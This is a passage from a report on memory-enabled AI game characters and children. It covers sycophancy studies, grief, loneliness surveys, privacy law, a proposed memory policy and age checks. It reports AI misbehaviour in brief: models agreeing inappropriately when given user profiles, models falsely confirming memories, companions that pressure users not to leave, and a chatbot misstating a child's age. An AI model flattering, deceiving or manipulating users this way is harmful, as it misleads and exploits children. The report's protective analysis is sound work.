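Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot conversations from 38 US college students, who each asked about 90 questions. They asked five models for personal advice, with and without information from those conversations, and measured how readily the models sided with the user. With a memory profile of the student, agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. It didn't change significantly for GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. Some of the increase may be unrelated to the user, because Gemini also became 9% more agreeable when given an invented conversation.

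In the second test, reported in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users. They counted only agreement with claims that called for correction or doubt, since agreeing with someone is often right. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. It rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini).

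Suppose the girl says, "Everyone at school hates me, so there's no point going." A blacksmith with no record of her might question that. If his prompt already contains "The player hates school," he may be more likely to go along with it. The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message. A memory system like Convai's loads stored facts before the character first speaks, which puts them close to the player's opening remarks, where the effect was largest.

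A profile of the wrong person had almost no effect on inappropriate agreement, which is reassuring about some kinds of memory. A record that the player delivered five iron bars, for example, gives the model little to agree with when she talks about school. The risk seems to come mainly from personal facts, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that long personal conversations raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points even when they were someone else's.

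Neither group tested a model playing a game character, and the role may matter. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), which tested nine models with randomly generated user profiles, reports that the effect on a model's independence depends on its role. A gruff smith may or may not resist a child's opinions better than a supportive adviser.

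### Spending pressure and grief

The evidence is thinnest on spending, because none of these experiments measured purchases. De Freitas and colleagues cite research in which chatbots tailored persuasive messages to information about a person, and they note that companion apps make money by keeping users engaged. But they studied what happens when users say goodbye, not sales.

The earlier example, in which the girl mentioned her dog and was then offered a puppy, shows how this could happen. Studios can prevent it more easily than the other harms, by never giving the shop access to personal records.

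Grief is better documented, though only through individual cases. De Freitas and colleagues mention that users of the companion app Replika reported something like grief when the company removed erotic roleplay. The closest case involving children is Moxie, an AI robot for children aged about 5 to 10. Its maker, Embodied, announced in December 2024 that it was closing after an investment fell through. Moxie relied on the company's servers, so owners expected it to stop working, and some parents posted videos of their children in tears. The company later released software that let owners run the robot from a home computer.

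Some children were very upset by Moxie's closure, but the case doesn't establish how many, how long their distress lasted or whether the robot's memory made it worse. Moxie was also an expensive toy with a face, kept in the child's home, and children cry over lost toys that have no memory. One kind of loss does require memory. If a studio resets a blacksmith character who remembered a child, he will still be at the forge but will no longer know her.

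### Surveys about loneliness and trust

Surveys cover far more young people than the experiments do, but they are much weaker evidence about cause.

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries (15,925, according to a Russian newspaper report, Век's *Исследование* (2026)). According to Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), 33% had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness.

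The researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains the link. The link could appear just because lonely people are more likely to use AI. In an invented example, 50 of 100 lonely teenagers use an AI friend, as do 25 of 100 teenagers who aren't lonely. Two thirds of the users are lonely, compared with 40% of the non-users, even though the AI hasn't made anyone lonelier.

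A third factor could also explain both the loneliness and the use of AI. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026), which appears to describe the same survey, reports that wellbeing was tied more closely to safety at home, family finances and supportive relationships than to online habits. Feeling unsafe at home, for example, might make a teenager both lonely and more likely to turn to AI. Gault adds that about 93% of the young people had at least one strong friendship in person, so few of those with AI companions can have been friendless.

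Internet Matters surveyed 1,000 UK children aged 9 to 17 for *Me, myself and AI* (2025). Nearly two thirds used chatbots. Of these, 40% had no concerns about following a chatbot's advice, and another 36% weren't sure whether they should be concerned. Talking to a chatbot felt like talking to a friend for 35% of users, and for 50% of users the charity classed as vulnerable, such as children with special educational needs.

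These answers describe attitudes at one moment. A child may trust chatbots because they have given her good advice about what to wear, or because she trusts most adults as well. She may have felt that way before she ever used one. Neither survey's published findings separate AI that remembers its users from AI that forgets them.

### From companion apps to the forge

A companion app offers little besides conversation, whereas the girl may spend only five minutes of an hour's play at the forge, so an attachment has less time to grow. Such short visits wouldn't protect her from remarks meant to keep her from leaving, since these worked on the adults in the experiment after five minutes of talk.

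The studio also has less reason than the app company to keep her talking. She is still playing when she leaves the forge to look for iron, whereas an app loses its user when the conversation ends. The studio's incentive is closer to the app company's when she wants to log off, or when a platform pays developers for engagement, as Fortnite does. Flourish's clean record suggests that an app's purpose makes a difference, though one app out of six is weak evidence.

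The presence of other players could reduce the risk. If a girl visits the village with two school friends, their joking may keep her from taking the blacksmith too seriously, and she may be less willing to confide in him while they can hear. In a single-player game, he may be the only one who ever answers her. None of the studies above examined whether other players make a difference.

The effect of the fictional setting is harder to judge. Adults in the experiment disliked a companion that pretended to grab them by the arm and said they weren't going, and a third of the replies researchers examined in that group were negative. The same line from a guard in an adventure game might sound like the start of a quest. A player who knows that the guard is invented may ignore it, or she may accept pressure that she would recognise elsewhere. But the dog is real, so when the blacksmith mentions it,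 the conversation is no longer only about the game, and a ten-year-old may find it harder to remember that the blacksmith is only a character.

The findings on agreement probably apply best to game characters, because they concern what a model does with facts in its prompt, and game characters use the same kind of model. How the blacksmith behaves when a player says goodbye depends much more on his persona prompt, and attachment is the hardest to predict.

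### When forgetting does harm

Suppose the girl tells the blacksmith that her uncle hits her, and he rightly urges her to tell a teacher. The next day he greets her with "Welcome, traveller. What do you need?" She might conclude that what she told him didn't matter, or that speaking up changes nothing. Most children have other people to tell, but in the Internet Matters survey, 12% of the children who used chatbots did so because they had no one else to speak to, and the figure was 23% among vulnerable children.

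A character that doesn't remember past conversations can't connect hints that a child may be unsafe at home. If a girl says on Monday that she is scared of the weekend, on Wednesday that her arm hurts and on Friday that she doesn't want to go home, each conversation may look harmless by itself.

Worse, the blacksmith may claim to remember something he has no record of. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants with memory, includes what it calls memory-level sycophancy, in which a model confirms memories that its records don't contain. If the girl asks, "You remember what I told you about my uncle?" and the blacksmith falsely says, "Of course," she may believe that somebody knows what she said.

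This case is supported more by argument than by measurement. The younger children in the robot experiment took it well when the robot forgot, but it had forgotten their games, not a secret. Leite and colleagues also describe a study of a computer tutor that referred to earlier sessions. Students did better with it than with a tutor that didn't, but they liked it less, so people don't always want to be remembered.

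The blacksmith can avoid most of this harm without storing the disclosure. He could say, "I won't remember this tomorrow, so please tell someone who will." This is honest and gives her a reason to go to an adult. It doesn't help with the scattered hints, but a memory might.

### The missing experiment

The trial suggested earlier would compare three versions of the blacksmith: one that saves nothing between visits, one that saves only game events, and one that also saves what players say about their lives. All three need the same model, persona prompt, filters and session memory. Randomly assigning children to the versions would spread lonely children about evenly among them.

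The trial should last at least two months. Children's happy reactions, averaged over the three versions of the robot, fell by half between the second conversation and the fourth, so a short trial might mostly measure novelty. Researchers should assign children separately within age groups, such as 8 to 10, 11 to 13 and 14 to 17, in case the character's memory affects each group differently. Siblings should get the same version, because otherwise they will compare their experiences.

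Leite and colleagues had about 22 children per version, enough to detect only large differences reliably. A trial with 400 per version would have about an 80% chance of detecting a small average difference, a fifth of a standard deviation, on a measure such as a loneliness scale. Researchers would need more children to study rare problems. If 3% of children developed a problem with one blacksmith and 6% with another, it would take about 750 per version to have the same chance of detecting the difference.

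| Possible harm | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Attachment | Time with friends and family, and whom the child would tell about a problem |
| Reluctance to leave | Time between saying goodbye and logging off, and play after bedtime |
| Too much agreement | How often the blacksmith agrees with a claim he should question |
| Spending pressure | How often he uses a personal fact to promote a purchase |
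| Grief | Mood and sleep in the weeks after the game closes |
| Forgotten disclosures | Whether a child who told him about a problem also told an adult |

Researchers should choose one main outcome before they start, because with six or more to pick from, one may look alarming by chance. They should also include children who stop playing in the analysis, because those children may have quit because they disliked the character or their parents stepped in.

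Nobody should test manipulation on children to see whether it works. Every version of the character in a trial should follow the design rules, and the trial should have a separate crisis filter, consent from parents and children, and a clinician who can stop it. Researchers could study the most dangerous questions first with simulated players. They could run thousands of conversations with and without the record about the dog, and count how often the blacksmith agrees too readily, delays a goodbye or tries to sell something. If the record makes his lines clearly worse, they should fix that before any child talks to him.

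Roblox limits cross-session memory to adults, so the trial couldn't take place there, and New York's law will probably rule out the third version for children in the state from January 2027. A studio could still run the trial in its own game outside New York. If the children who met the third blacksmith did no worse than those who met the second, the argument against letting characters remember minors' personal details would be much weaker. If they also did no better, a studio would have little reason to save details such as what a child says about her dog.

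## What may be stored about a child, and for how long?

Privacy law limits what a game may save about a child, whether or not a character's memory harms the child. In the United States, a company needs a parent's consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13, and it can't keep the information forever. European and UK law requires companies to keep no more than they need. None of these laws mentions game characters or sets a number of days, so each studio must set its own limits.

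### The US rules for children under 13

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998, tightened its rules under the act in 2025 and gave companies until April 22, 2026, to comply with most of the changes. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) applies to online services directed to children under 13, and to other services whose operators know they are collecting personal information from a child that young. A game that attracts children but isn't mainly for them can ask players' ages and apply the rules only to those under 13. Until a player has answered, the game's characters shouldn't save anything personal about her.

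A child's name, address and voice recordings are personal information. A fact about her also counts once the company combines it with an identifier, such as her name or a device ID. "The player's dog has died" would therefore count if the game stored it under her account, which it would have to do for a game character to know whose dog had died.

EdLaw's *Notice, verifiable parental consent, review rights and conditioning* reproduces the current rules, which require a company to get a parent's consent "before any collection, use, or disclosure of personal information from children". A parent can consent by, for example, using a payment card or submitting a photo ID that the company matches to a picture of the parent's face. Parents can later ask to see what the company has collected, have it deleted and forbid further collection.

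Even with consent, a company can't require a child to disclose more than a game reasonably needs before letting her play. For example, the blacksmith couldn't require the girl's real name before selling her a sword.

An exception for voice recordings grew out of the FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding the Applicability of the COPPA Rule* (2017). A company can collect a recording without consent if it collects no other personal information, uses the recording only to respond to the child's request, doesn't disclose it, and "deletes it immediately after responding". This probably doesn't cover a character that remembers what a child says, because turning the girl's words into a memory record is another use of them. Read strictly, the exception might not even cover session memory, since the blacksmith uses her remark again ten minutes later. A cautious studio would get a parent's permission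 before any conversation, as Epic did for Darth Vader. Fenwick's *FTC's New COPPA Guidance on Recording Children's Voices* also warned that, under the 2017 version, a toy or app needs consent if it asks a child to say her name.

The most important change for memory concerns retention. The federal rule states, "Personal information collected online from a child may not be retained indefinitely" (eCFR, *Data retention and deletion requirements*). A company can keep the information only while it reasonably needs it for the specific purpose it was collected for. It must have a written policy that states the purpose, the business need and "a timeframe for deletion". *What the Amended COPPA Rule Means for Data Retention Practices* (Newby, Razmazma and colleagues) says the policy has to be in the privacy notice itself, and a link to another page isn't enough. Bedoya (2025), then an FTC commissioner,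 wrote a separate statement just to stress this change.

Epic asked the FTC to let games keep some data indefinitely, including children's scores, communications and purchases, because players expect to find them when they return. The FTC declined, but said a company could keep data for a set time after a child last used the service if it had a business need and explained it in its policy. A game character's memories of a child could be kept on the same terms.

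A studio must also let a parent agree to the memory without agreeing to the disclosure of the child's information to other companies, unless that disclosure is "integral to the website or online service". Sending the girl's question to the company whose model writes the blacksmith's answer is probably integral. According to the FTC, disclosure for advertising or for training AI is not, so it needs separate consent. This requirement covers only disclosure to other companies, so a studio that wanted to train its own model on children's conversations could ask for permission in its original request to parents.

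The FTC considered limits on techniques that keep children playing, and one organisation asked it to address AI chatbots in particular, but the FTC adopted no such limits. COPPA therefore restricts what a game may store about a child, but it doesn't prevent a character from saying "I missed you" to keep the child playing.

### The rules in Europe and the UK

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people of all ages, and the UK has kept its own version. Under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. Companies can't keep data that identifies someone for longer than the purpose requires, and people can ask them to erase it, including data that an online service collected from them as children. Data about health, religion or sexual orientation has extra protection, so a company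 generally needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground to use it. If an online service relies on consent, a parent must give it for a child under 16, though countries can lower that age to 13, as the UK has.

The Children's Code (*Age appropriate design*), from the UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applies these principles to services that under-18s are likely to use. One of its 15 standards is minimisation, which the UK government's *Child online safety* summarises as collecting and retaining only "the minimum amount of personal data you need from children". Settings must also be "high privacy" by default unless the company can show a compelling reason for a different default, which suggests that a character's personal memory should start switched off.

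The ICO's *Recommended actions in the Children's code* calls for prominent tools that help children see, correct and erase their data. The ICO's *Top tips for games designers* suggests that, until the studio has confirmed a parent's consent, it could let the child play a core part of the game that uses no personal data. The blacksmith's game could do this easily, because he can sell swords without remembering the player.

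A regulator would likely ask whether the studio could offer much the same game with less data. The example of the blacksmith, who remembers only the girl's order, suggests that it could. A studio might argue that what the dog remembers falls within "the minimum" because remembering personal details is the purpose of the feature, but the same argument would let a studio store everything about a child by designing a character to remember everything.

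### Enforcement so far

Regulators have acted against a game, a toy and a companion app over children's data. None of these cases was about a character's memory, but a studio that builds a character with memory could make the same mistakes.

According to the law firm Reed Smith, the FTC alleged that Cognosphere marketed the game Genshin Impact to children under 13 and collected their personal information without parental consent. The FTC says Cognosphere agreed to pay $20 million and to block children under 16 from making purchases without a parent's consent. The payment also settled claims about the game's loot boxes.

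Mondaq's *FTC COPPA enforcement still alive and well* reports that Apitor, which makes a robot toy, used another company's software with the robot, and that this software collected children's locations without telling their parents. Under the proposed settlement, Apitor would have to ensure that all the outside software it uses complies with COPPA, and delete the information unless it corrected the violation. It would also owe $500,000, but payment would be suspended because of its finances. A game studio that uses another company's software to store its characters' memories takes a similar risk.

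Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of the companion app Replika, €5 million. Luka said minors couldn't use the app but had no age checks until February 2023, according to *AI*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's privacy regulators. The notice lists data minimisation among the principles infringed. Digital Policy Alert's *Data protection authority fined Replika chatbot provider Luka EUR 5 million* adds that Luka's privacy policy gave no retention periods and didn't clearly separate chatting with users from developing the model.

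Regulators are also asking about the kinds of records a remembering character would produce. In 2025, the FTC ordered seven AI chatbot companies to describe users' conversations and the summaries and inferences they make from them, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*. In March 2026, Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) published a letter urging the FTC to investigate sellers of AI toys for COPPA violations.

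The UK's ICO is reviewing 10 popular mobile games, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Set to Check If Mobile Games Comply with Children's Code*. The review covers default privacy settings, location and targeted advertising, and may extend to other problems the ICO finds. In the ICO's *Children's online privacy in mobile games under spotlight* (2025), commissioner John Edwards says many mobile games have design features that can be "especially intrusive".

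### Where one spoken sentence goes

Several companies may handle a single remark. Suppose the blacksmith is on a Fortnite island and the girl says into her microphone, "My dog died." Epic Games described most of the route in its April 2026 announcement:

1. The girl's computer or console sends the sound to Epic's service.
2. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite processes the audio in Google's cloud and writes a reply. Epic's developer documentation says that Epic hosts the models itself, which may mean that it runs them in its own account there.
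3. Safety software checks the reply.
4. ElevenLabs' software turns the reply into speech. It doesn't need the girl's recording, but if the blacksmith says "I'm sorry about your dog," his line repeats what she told him.
5. The game plays the line, and the conversation clears after the round.

| Who | What reaches them | What the announcement says about keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Epic | The girl's voice and the reply | "Epic does not store player audio" |
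| Google, as model supplier | The girl's voice, the prompt and the reply | Google's cloud processes the conversation; no retention period |
| ElevenLabs, as voice supplier | The text of the reply | No retention period |
| The island's developer | Any data the character passes to the island's code | Nothing specific |
| A long-term memory store | Nothing, unless the developer builds one | Describes memory only within the game session |

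Epic's sentence covers only audio, whereas Disney's promise about Darth Vader also covered transcripts. Epic may well treat transcripts the same way, but a parent can't tell from the announcement. A better statement would name each company that receives a child's data, what it receives and when it deletes that data. COPPA already requires some of this. According to eCFR's *Notice*, a company must tell parents which companies, or kinds of company, it discloses a child's information to. If it relies on the exception, it must also say that it deletes voice recordings immediately.

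In a studio's own game that remembers players between sessions, a program would also reduce the remark to "The player's dog has died" and save that in the studio's database, probably with an embedding and a backup copy. Deleting the recording would remove none of these, even if every supplier kept its promise to store nothing.

A game that runs the model on the player's own computer, as Ella's does, can avoid sending the player's remarks to suppliers. If nothing leaves the computer, the studio may not have collected the remark in COPPA's sense. But a brother who uses the same computer might still find it.

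### A memory policy, field by field

The policy below is for all players under 18. It is stricter than the law in several places, and its time limits are suggestions.

| Field | Rule |
|---|---|
| Game events | Allowed. The game's code chooses them from a fixed list, such as "delivered item" or "finished quest". |
| Name and preferences | Allowed with consent, which a parent gives for younger players. The player enters a nickname and picks preferences from a menu. |
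| Health, family, location, school, sexuality | Forbidden, even with consent. |
| Anything else about life outside the game | Forbidden. |
| Expiry | Game events go 12 months after the player's last visit, and names and preferences after 90 days. |
| View | The player can read every record in plain language. So can a parent, if the player is under 13. |
| Deletion | Deleting a record also deletes every summary, embedding and other copy made from it. |
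| Separation | Each character can use only its own records, and no other game can use any of them. |
| Other uses | Neither the studio nor its suppliers may use the records for advertising or for training AI. |

The fourth row exists because a list of forbidden subjects always has gaps. The death of a player's dog doesn't fall under health, location, school or sexuality, and a studio could argue that a dog isn't family. If the code has no field for such a fact, nobody has to decide whether it is forbidden. Preferences come from a menu for the same reason. A blacksmith character can safely remember that a player likes axes, but an open question about the player's favourite food could produce a record of her allergy or religion.

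COPPA would let a studio save the fact about the dog if a parent consented and the studio set a deletion date, although New York's new law would stop the character from using it with a minor. The policy leaves it out because nobody has shown that children benefit when a character remembers such things, and because the studio would have to protect every such record from leaks, mistakes and relatives who might try to read it.

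Ninety days is long enough for a character to remember a child's nickname when she returns after the summer holidays. The studio keeps records of game events longer because they work like a saved game, and a player who has ordered a sword should get it. The studio could warn players a month before their records expire.

Deletion is the hardest part to build. The system has to track which records went into each summary. When a player deletes a record, the system removes its embedding and every summary that used it, then writes new summaries from the remaining records. If it no longer has the original records, it should delete the whole summary rather than edit it, because a model asked to cut one fact out of a paragraph may leave a trace of it. Backups need their own deletion date, and the studio has to pass the deletion request to any supplier that holds a copy. These steps don't remove the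 record from a model trained on it, because the model contains no separate entry for the child that anyone could delete.

Under the policy, characters don't share records, because a girl who speaks to the blacksmith hasn't chosen to speak to the whole village. Games that combined their records could build a profile of her that no single game holds. Viewing her records also lets her spot a false one, such as one about her brother.

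Someone outside the studio should check that the game follows the policy. ESRB already runs an FTC-approved programme that assesses companies' compliance with COPPA at least once a year. That programme could examine a character's memory, even though memory doesn't affect ESRB's age ratings. ESRB might not welcome the work, as it told the FTC that the new security checks could turn such programmes into auditors of data security systems.

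### The blacksmith's records under the policy

Suppose on her first visit the girl also asks the blacksmith to call her Ash and says she likes curved swords. Suppose too that a parent has agreed to let the game store names and preferences. The policy doesn't allow records taken from conversation, so the game shows her a short form where she can enter the nickname and choose the type of sword.

| Possible record | Does the game save it? | When it goes |
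|---|---|---|
| "Player delivered five iron bars and ordered a sword." | Yes | 12 months after her last visit |
| "Nickname: Ash." | Yes | 90 days after her last visit |
| "Preferred sword: curved." | Yes | 90 days after her last visit |
| "The player's dog has died." | No | At the end of the session |
| "The player hates school." | No | At the end of the session |
| A summary of the conversation | No, because it mixes her order with the dog and school | At the end of the session |
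| The recording of her voice | No | As soon as he has replied |

The following Monday the character can say, "Welcome back, Ash. Your sword is ready, and I gave it a good curve." If a parent has deleted the nickname and the preference, he says only that the sword is ready. If the parent never consented, the girl can still buy swords from him.

The policy does not allow the blacksmith to wait until the girl mentions her dog and then recall what she said last week.

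### A child who discloses abuse or self-harm

Suppose the girl tells the blacksmith that her uncle hits her. Under the policy, the game loses this when she logs off. But a trained person who read it that day might be able to get help for her, and an investigator might later need her exact words.

COPPA's exception for protecting a child's safety fits badly when a child reports abuse by a family member. It lets a company collect the names and contact details of the child and a parent without prior consent, as long as the company makes reasonable efforts to notify the parent. The notice must say that the parent can refuse the use of the information and have it deleted. If the parent is hurting the child, or protecting a relative who is, the company would be alerting someone who has a reason to refuse. Another exception lets a company collect a child's name and contact details to give information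 to the police, where other laws permit it, without notifying the parent. Neither exception mentions what the child said.

A parent could also ask to see the disclosure if the studio saved it. COPPA protects a company that follows reasonable procedures and shows a parent a child's information in good faith, but its section on parents' requests doesn't similarly protect a company that withholds information to keep the child safe. The GDPR is more flexible, because the right to erasure has exceptions, such as when the law requires a company to keep the data. UK law also allows organisations to use sensitive data without consent in some cases to safeguard a child.

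Saving every remark that a crisis filter flags would be a mistake. The filter in the earlier example flagged 59 remarks a day, 50 of which were only about the game. If the studio saved them all, after a year it would have about 18,000 records falsely suggesting that a child wanted to die.

A reasonable compromise is to keep disclosures out of the character's memory and put the few that need action in a separate safety file. The game would show its fixed message first. If the remark suggested serious danger, a trained staff member would read it and the lines around it, then decide whether to contact the authorities. If they decided not to, the studio would delete the record within, say, 72 hours. Otherwise, it would keep the record for as long as the authorities needed it. The character would have no access to the file, and it wouldn't appear in the parent's ordinary view. The studio should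 get legal advice beforehand on how to answer a parent who asks for the file.

The fixed message should also tell the child that someone at the studio may read what she said. Otherwise, the blacksmith misleads her when he says "I won't remember this tomorrow."

A studio without trained staff shouldn't keep such a file. A report of abuse that nobody reads doesn't help the child, and she may stop looking for help because she thinks she has already told someone. Even a well-run file would miss hints spread over several visits if no single hint looked serious.

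### A teenager whose parent can read the memory

Suppose a 15-year-old boy tells the blacksmith that he thinks he is gay, the game saves it, and his mother opens the memory view. COPPA gives her no right to see the record, because it covers only children under 13. The UK's Children's Code protects him until he is 18. If the game lets his mother monitor him, it must give him "an obvious sign" while she does so, according to EdLaw. The *Explanatory Memorandum to the Age Appropriate Design Code 2020* says the code aims to respect parents' rights and duties and "the child's evolving capacity to make their own choices".

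His mother has a good reason to want access, because she may be the only person who can notice that a character is encouraging her son to hide things from her. A list of records is also easier to check than hours of conversation. But he could be in danger at home if she reacts badly, and a sign that she is reading won't protect anything he has already said. If he knows in advance that she can read everything, he may move to an app she doesn't know about.

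The policy removes most of this conflict because the game never saves the remark. His mother would find that he ordered a sword and likes axes. For a 12-year-old, not saving such remarks is the only dependable protection. A studio can't promise her that her parents won't see what it has saved, because COPPA entitles them to ask for it.

If a studio does save more about teenagers, it should show their parents less. Parents of players aged 13 to 17 could see whether memory is on, what kinds of records the game keeps and when those records expire, and they could switch memory off. Only the player could read the records, and they could delete one without their parents finding out. Some parents of 13-year-olds will want to see more, and they can still ask their child to go through the records with them.

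## Can age checks and parental controls be relied on?

Most rules for AI game characters depend on someone knowing how old the player is. An adults-only rule requires telling 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds. A warning label works only if a parent reads it and acts on it. Even design rules fail if a studio applies them only to minors and doesn't know which players are minors.

Age assurance covers any method of establishing a user's age, the simplest of which is to ask. Fortnite and Minecraft rely on the age players give, according to The Queenslander's *Online gaming giants told to lift safety standards* (2026), so a ten-year-old can pass as an adult by entering 1990 as her birth year.

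### How Roblox checks ages

Since January 2026, Roblox users everywhere have had to pass a face check before they can chat with other people. The player shows her face to the camera, and software from Persona estimates her age. Roblox then puts her in an age band: under 9, 9–12, 13–15, 16–17, or 18 and over. Roblox (2025) says it deletes the images and video immediately after processing.

A player can also prove her age with an identity document. A month after the requirement began, 45% of Roblox's 144 million daily users had completed one of the two checks, according to the company's *Moving Beyond Self-Reported Age* (2026). Of those, 35% were under 13, 38% were 13 to 17, and 27% were adults.

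After recording a user's age, Roblox monitors whether the account's activity fits it. Roblox's *Beyond the Selfie* (2026) describes separate models that analyze whom a user connects with, what and when they play, how they use the platform, and how they write. Each model gives a probability for every age band, and another model combines these probabilities. If the result doesn't fit the recorded age, Roblox can ask for another age check.

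Roblox acknowledges that behaviour is an imprecise guide to age, because parents may enjoy the same games as their children. The training data is also biased, because the most reliable labels come from people who completed a strong age check, and they differ from other users. Roblox reweights the data to compensate.

Roblox says that in its system's high-confidence estimates, the age band for adults matches the judgment of trained human reviewers more than 80% of the time. The reviewers can also be wrong, so this isn't quite an accuracy rate. Roblox also says that over 99% of high-confidence estimates stay in the same broad band from one day to the next, but this doesn't show that they are correct, since a system can make the same mistake every day.

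### Near the line at 18

In a letter to Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, Roblox reports that the face check's age estimates for under-18s are off by 1.4 years on average, based on tests by the Age Check Certification Scheme, a British certification body. None of the Roblox documents cited here gives the rate at which the check mistakes 17-year-olds for adults, which is needed to judge how well it can enforce an adults-only rule.

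The table shows roughly how often a minor would pass if the platform required an estimated age of at least 18, or at least 21 to be safe. The calculation assumes that the errors follow a bell curve, are equally likely to be too high or too low, and are the same size on average at every age.

| Real age | Passes if the estimate must be 18 | Passes if the estimate must be 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 17½ | 39% | 2% |
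| 16½ | 20% | 0.5% |
| 15½ | 8% | 0.1% |
| 14½ | 2% | Almost never |
| 12½ | 0.1% | Almost never |

With the cutoff at 18, about 14% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 would pass, assuming they are spread evenly over those ages. Given Roblox's mix of younger and older children, that is about 7% of all minors. The higher cutoff would stop nearly all of them, but about 61% of 20-year-olds would also fail and have to show a document.

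The calculation probably understates rare, large mistakes. e-Enfance's *Roblox launches Roblox Kids and Roblox Select* describes a mother who called the French child-protection group's helpline after the system judged her son to be an adult. The mistake let him bypass the parental controls, and she could find no way to reverse it. One case can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that an age error can defeat both the age check and the parental controls.

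Roblox now lets parents correct a child's age once, and users who are 18 or older can redo their own check once or show an identity document. An adult whom the software took for 15 has good reason to seek a correction, but a 16-year-old who passes as an adult does not, so her parents or the behavioural system would have to catch the mistake.

### Borrowed accounts and repeated attempts

Roblox told Ofcom that a child can get around the face check without fooling the camera, by using someone else's account or by sharing or switching devices with a sibling or an adult. A parent can also take the check on a child's behalf by mistake. Using a VPN to appear to be in another country doesn't work, because the rule applies worldwide.

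If a girl borrows her brother's account to talk to a blacksmith character that remembers players, the game will also mix up the two children's records.

Evidence from social media suggests that allowing repeated attempts also makes age checks less reliable. In *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*, the Australian regulator eSafety objected that under-16s could keep trying the same age check until they passed. By the calculation above, someone aged 17½ would have a 77% chance of passing at least once in three independent tries. The true figure would be lower because the same face tends to get similar estimates.

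Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms since December 2025. The following spring, 42.1% of 803 children aged 10 to 15 still had at least one such account, down from 52.4% just before or around the start of the ban, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026). This shows that many children can still have accounts despite a legal age limit. The 42.1% figure doesn't measure how often age checks fail, though, because it covers only social media accounts and some of the children may never have faced a check.

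### What Australia's regulator found on Roblox

In August 2026, eSafety accepted a court-enforceable undertaking from Roblox after testing the platform earlier in the year. eSafety found that adults could send connection requests to young children without a parent's consent, and that children and adults could reply to each other's posts in forums outside the games. Anyone on Roblox could also see children's profiles and lists of connections.

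These findings concern features that left children exposed even on a platform that checks ages, not errors in the face check's age estimates. A game with a character that remembers players could fail in the same way if the platform recorded a player as ten but the game loaded her conversations without checking that record.

Roblox believes it was already meeting its legal obligations, but it agreed to make changes within three months. It must also pay for an independent auditor to assess its safety measures, including how it uses age estimation. This is the first such audit under Australia's Online Safety Act. If the auditor publishes error rates by age, rating bodies and regulators will be able to judge adults-only rules better than they can from an average error of 1.4 years.

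### Guessing a child's age from what she says

A player who talks to a character also gives clues about her age. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five general chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, could use such clues to recognise children under 13. All five companies' policies barred children that young, though Google allowed them on accounts supervised by a parent.

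The researchers wrote messages from invented users aged 5, 7, 9 and 11, with spelling to match each age, and from invented teenagers and adults. Some messages stated the child's age or school year, while others only hinted at it through homework questions or favourite shows. After each message, they asked the chatbot to estimate the user's age.

When a child had stated her age, the chatbots correctly identified her as under 13 in 93% of the short conversations. After a single hint, they were right only 19% of the time, rising to 42% after six hints in a row. For the 11-year-old, they were right in only one of 15 conversations even after six hints.

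No chatbot blocked a child in any of the 720 conversations with child users, and a chatbot mentioned talking to an adult in only two of them. ChatGPT once calculated from a birth date that a user was five, then said it was joking and that the user was 16.

Figueira and colleagues also built a chatbot on a Gemini model and instructed it to end the conversation once it was confident that the user was under 13. It recognised the child in 59 of 60 conversations in which she had stated her age or school year. So a lack of ability doesn't seem to explain why the commercial chatbots failed to act.

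A studio could use the same method without blocking anyone. If the girl tells the blacksmith "I'm ten," the game could turn off his memory of her and ask for a parent's permission. Under US privacy law, her statement may also count as the studio knowing her age, and then the studio can't rely on the birth date she typed.

The method is much less useful around age 18, because a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old may be in the same class and have the same homework. The study didn't test that boundary closely. Players also lie and play roles, so someone who says "I'm only nine" may be speaking in character. If a game collected hints over several visits to improve its guess, it would have to store more of what children say.

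### How many parents use ratings and controls

PEGI surveyed 5,114 European parents whose children play video games, and 79% knew its age rating icons. Of those, half said they always followed the ratings when buying games for their children, and another quarter said they used the ratings but didn't always follow them. That means about 40% of all the parents surveyed said they always follow the ratings. The real share could be lower, since parents may exaggerate how careful they are.

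Fifty-two percent of the parents wanted the final say on what their child plays and how. Another 23% would let an outside body decide if they could overrule it, and only 11% would accept its decision without that option.

To oversee their child's contact with strangers in games, fewer parents used game settings or parental tools (30%) than talked with their child about appropriate behaviour (45%). Another 15% didn't regulate online contact at all. That share seems to have been 6% for children aged 6 to 12 and 25% for those aged 13 to 17. None of these figures concerns AI characters, and parents who have never heard of a character with memory are unlikely to look for a way to turn it off.

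This makes the default setting very important. If 30% of parents ever opened the settings and memory was on by default, a blacksmith character would remember the children of the other 70% whether or not their parents wanted it. If memory was off by default and only a parent could turn it on, he would forget those children each time they left. PEGI says it still has to consider a move towards parental tools that are off by default.

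### What parents want to see and change

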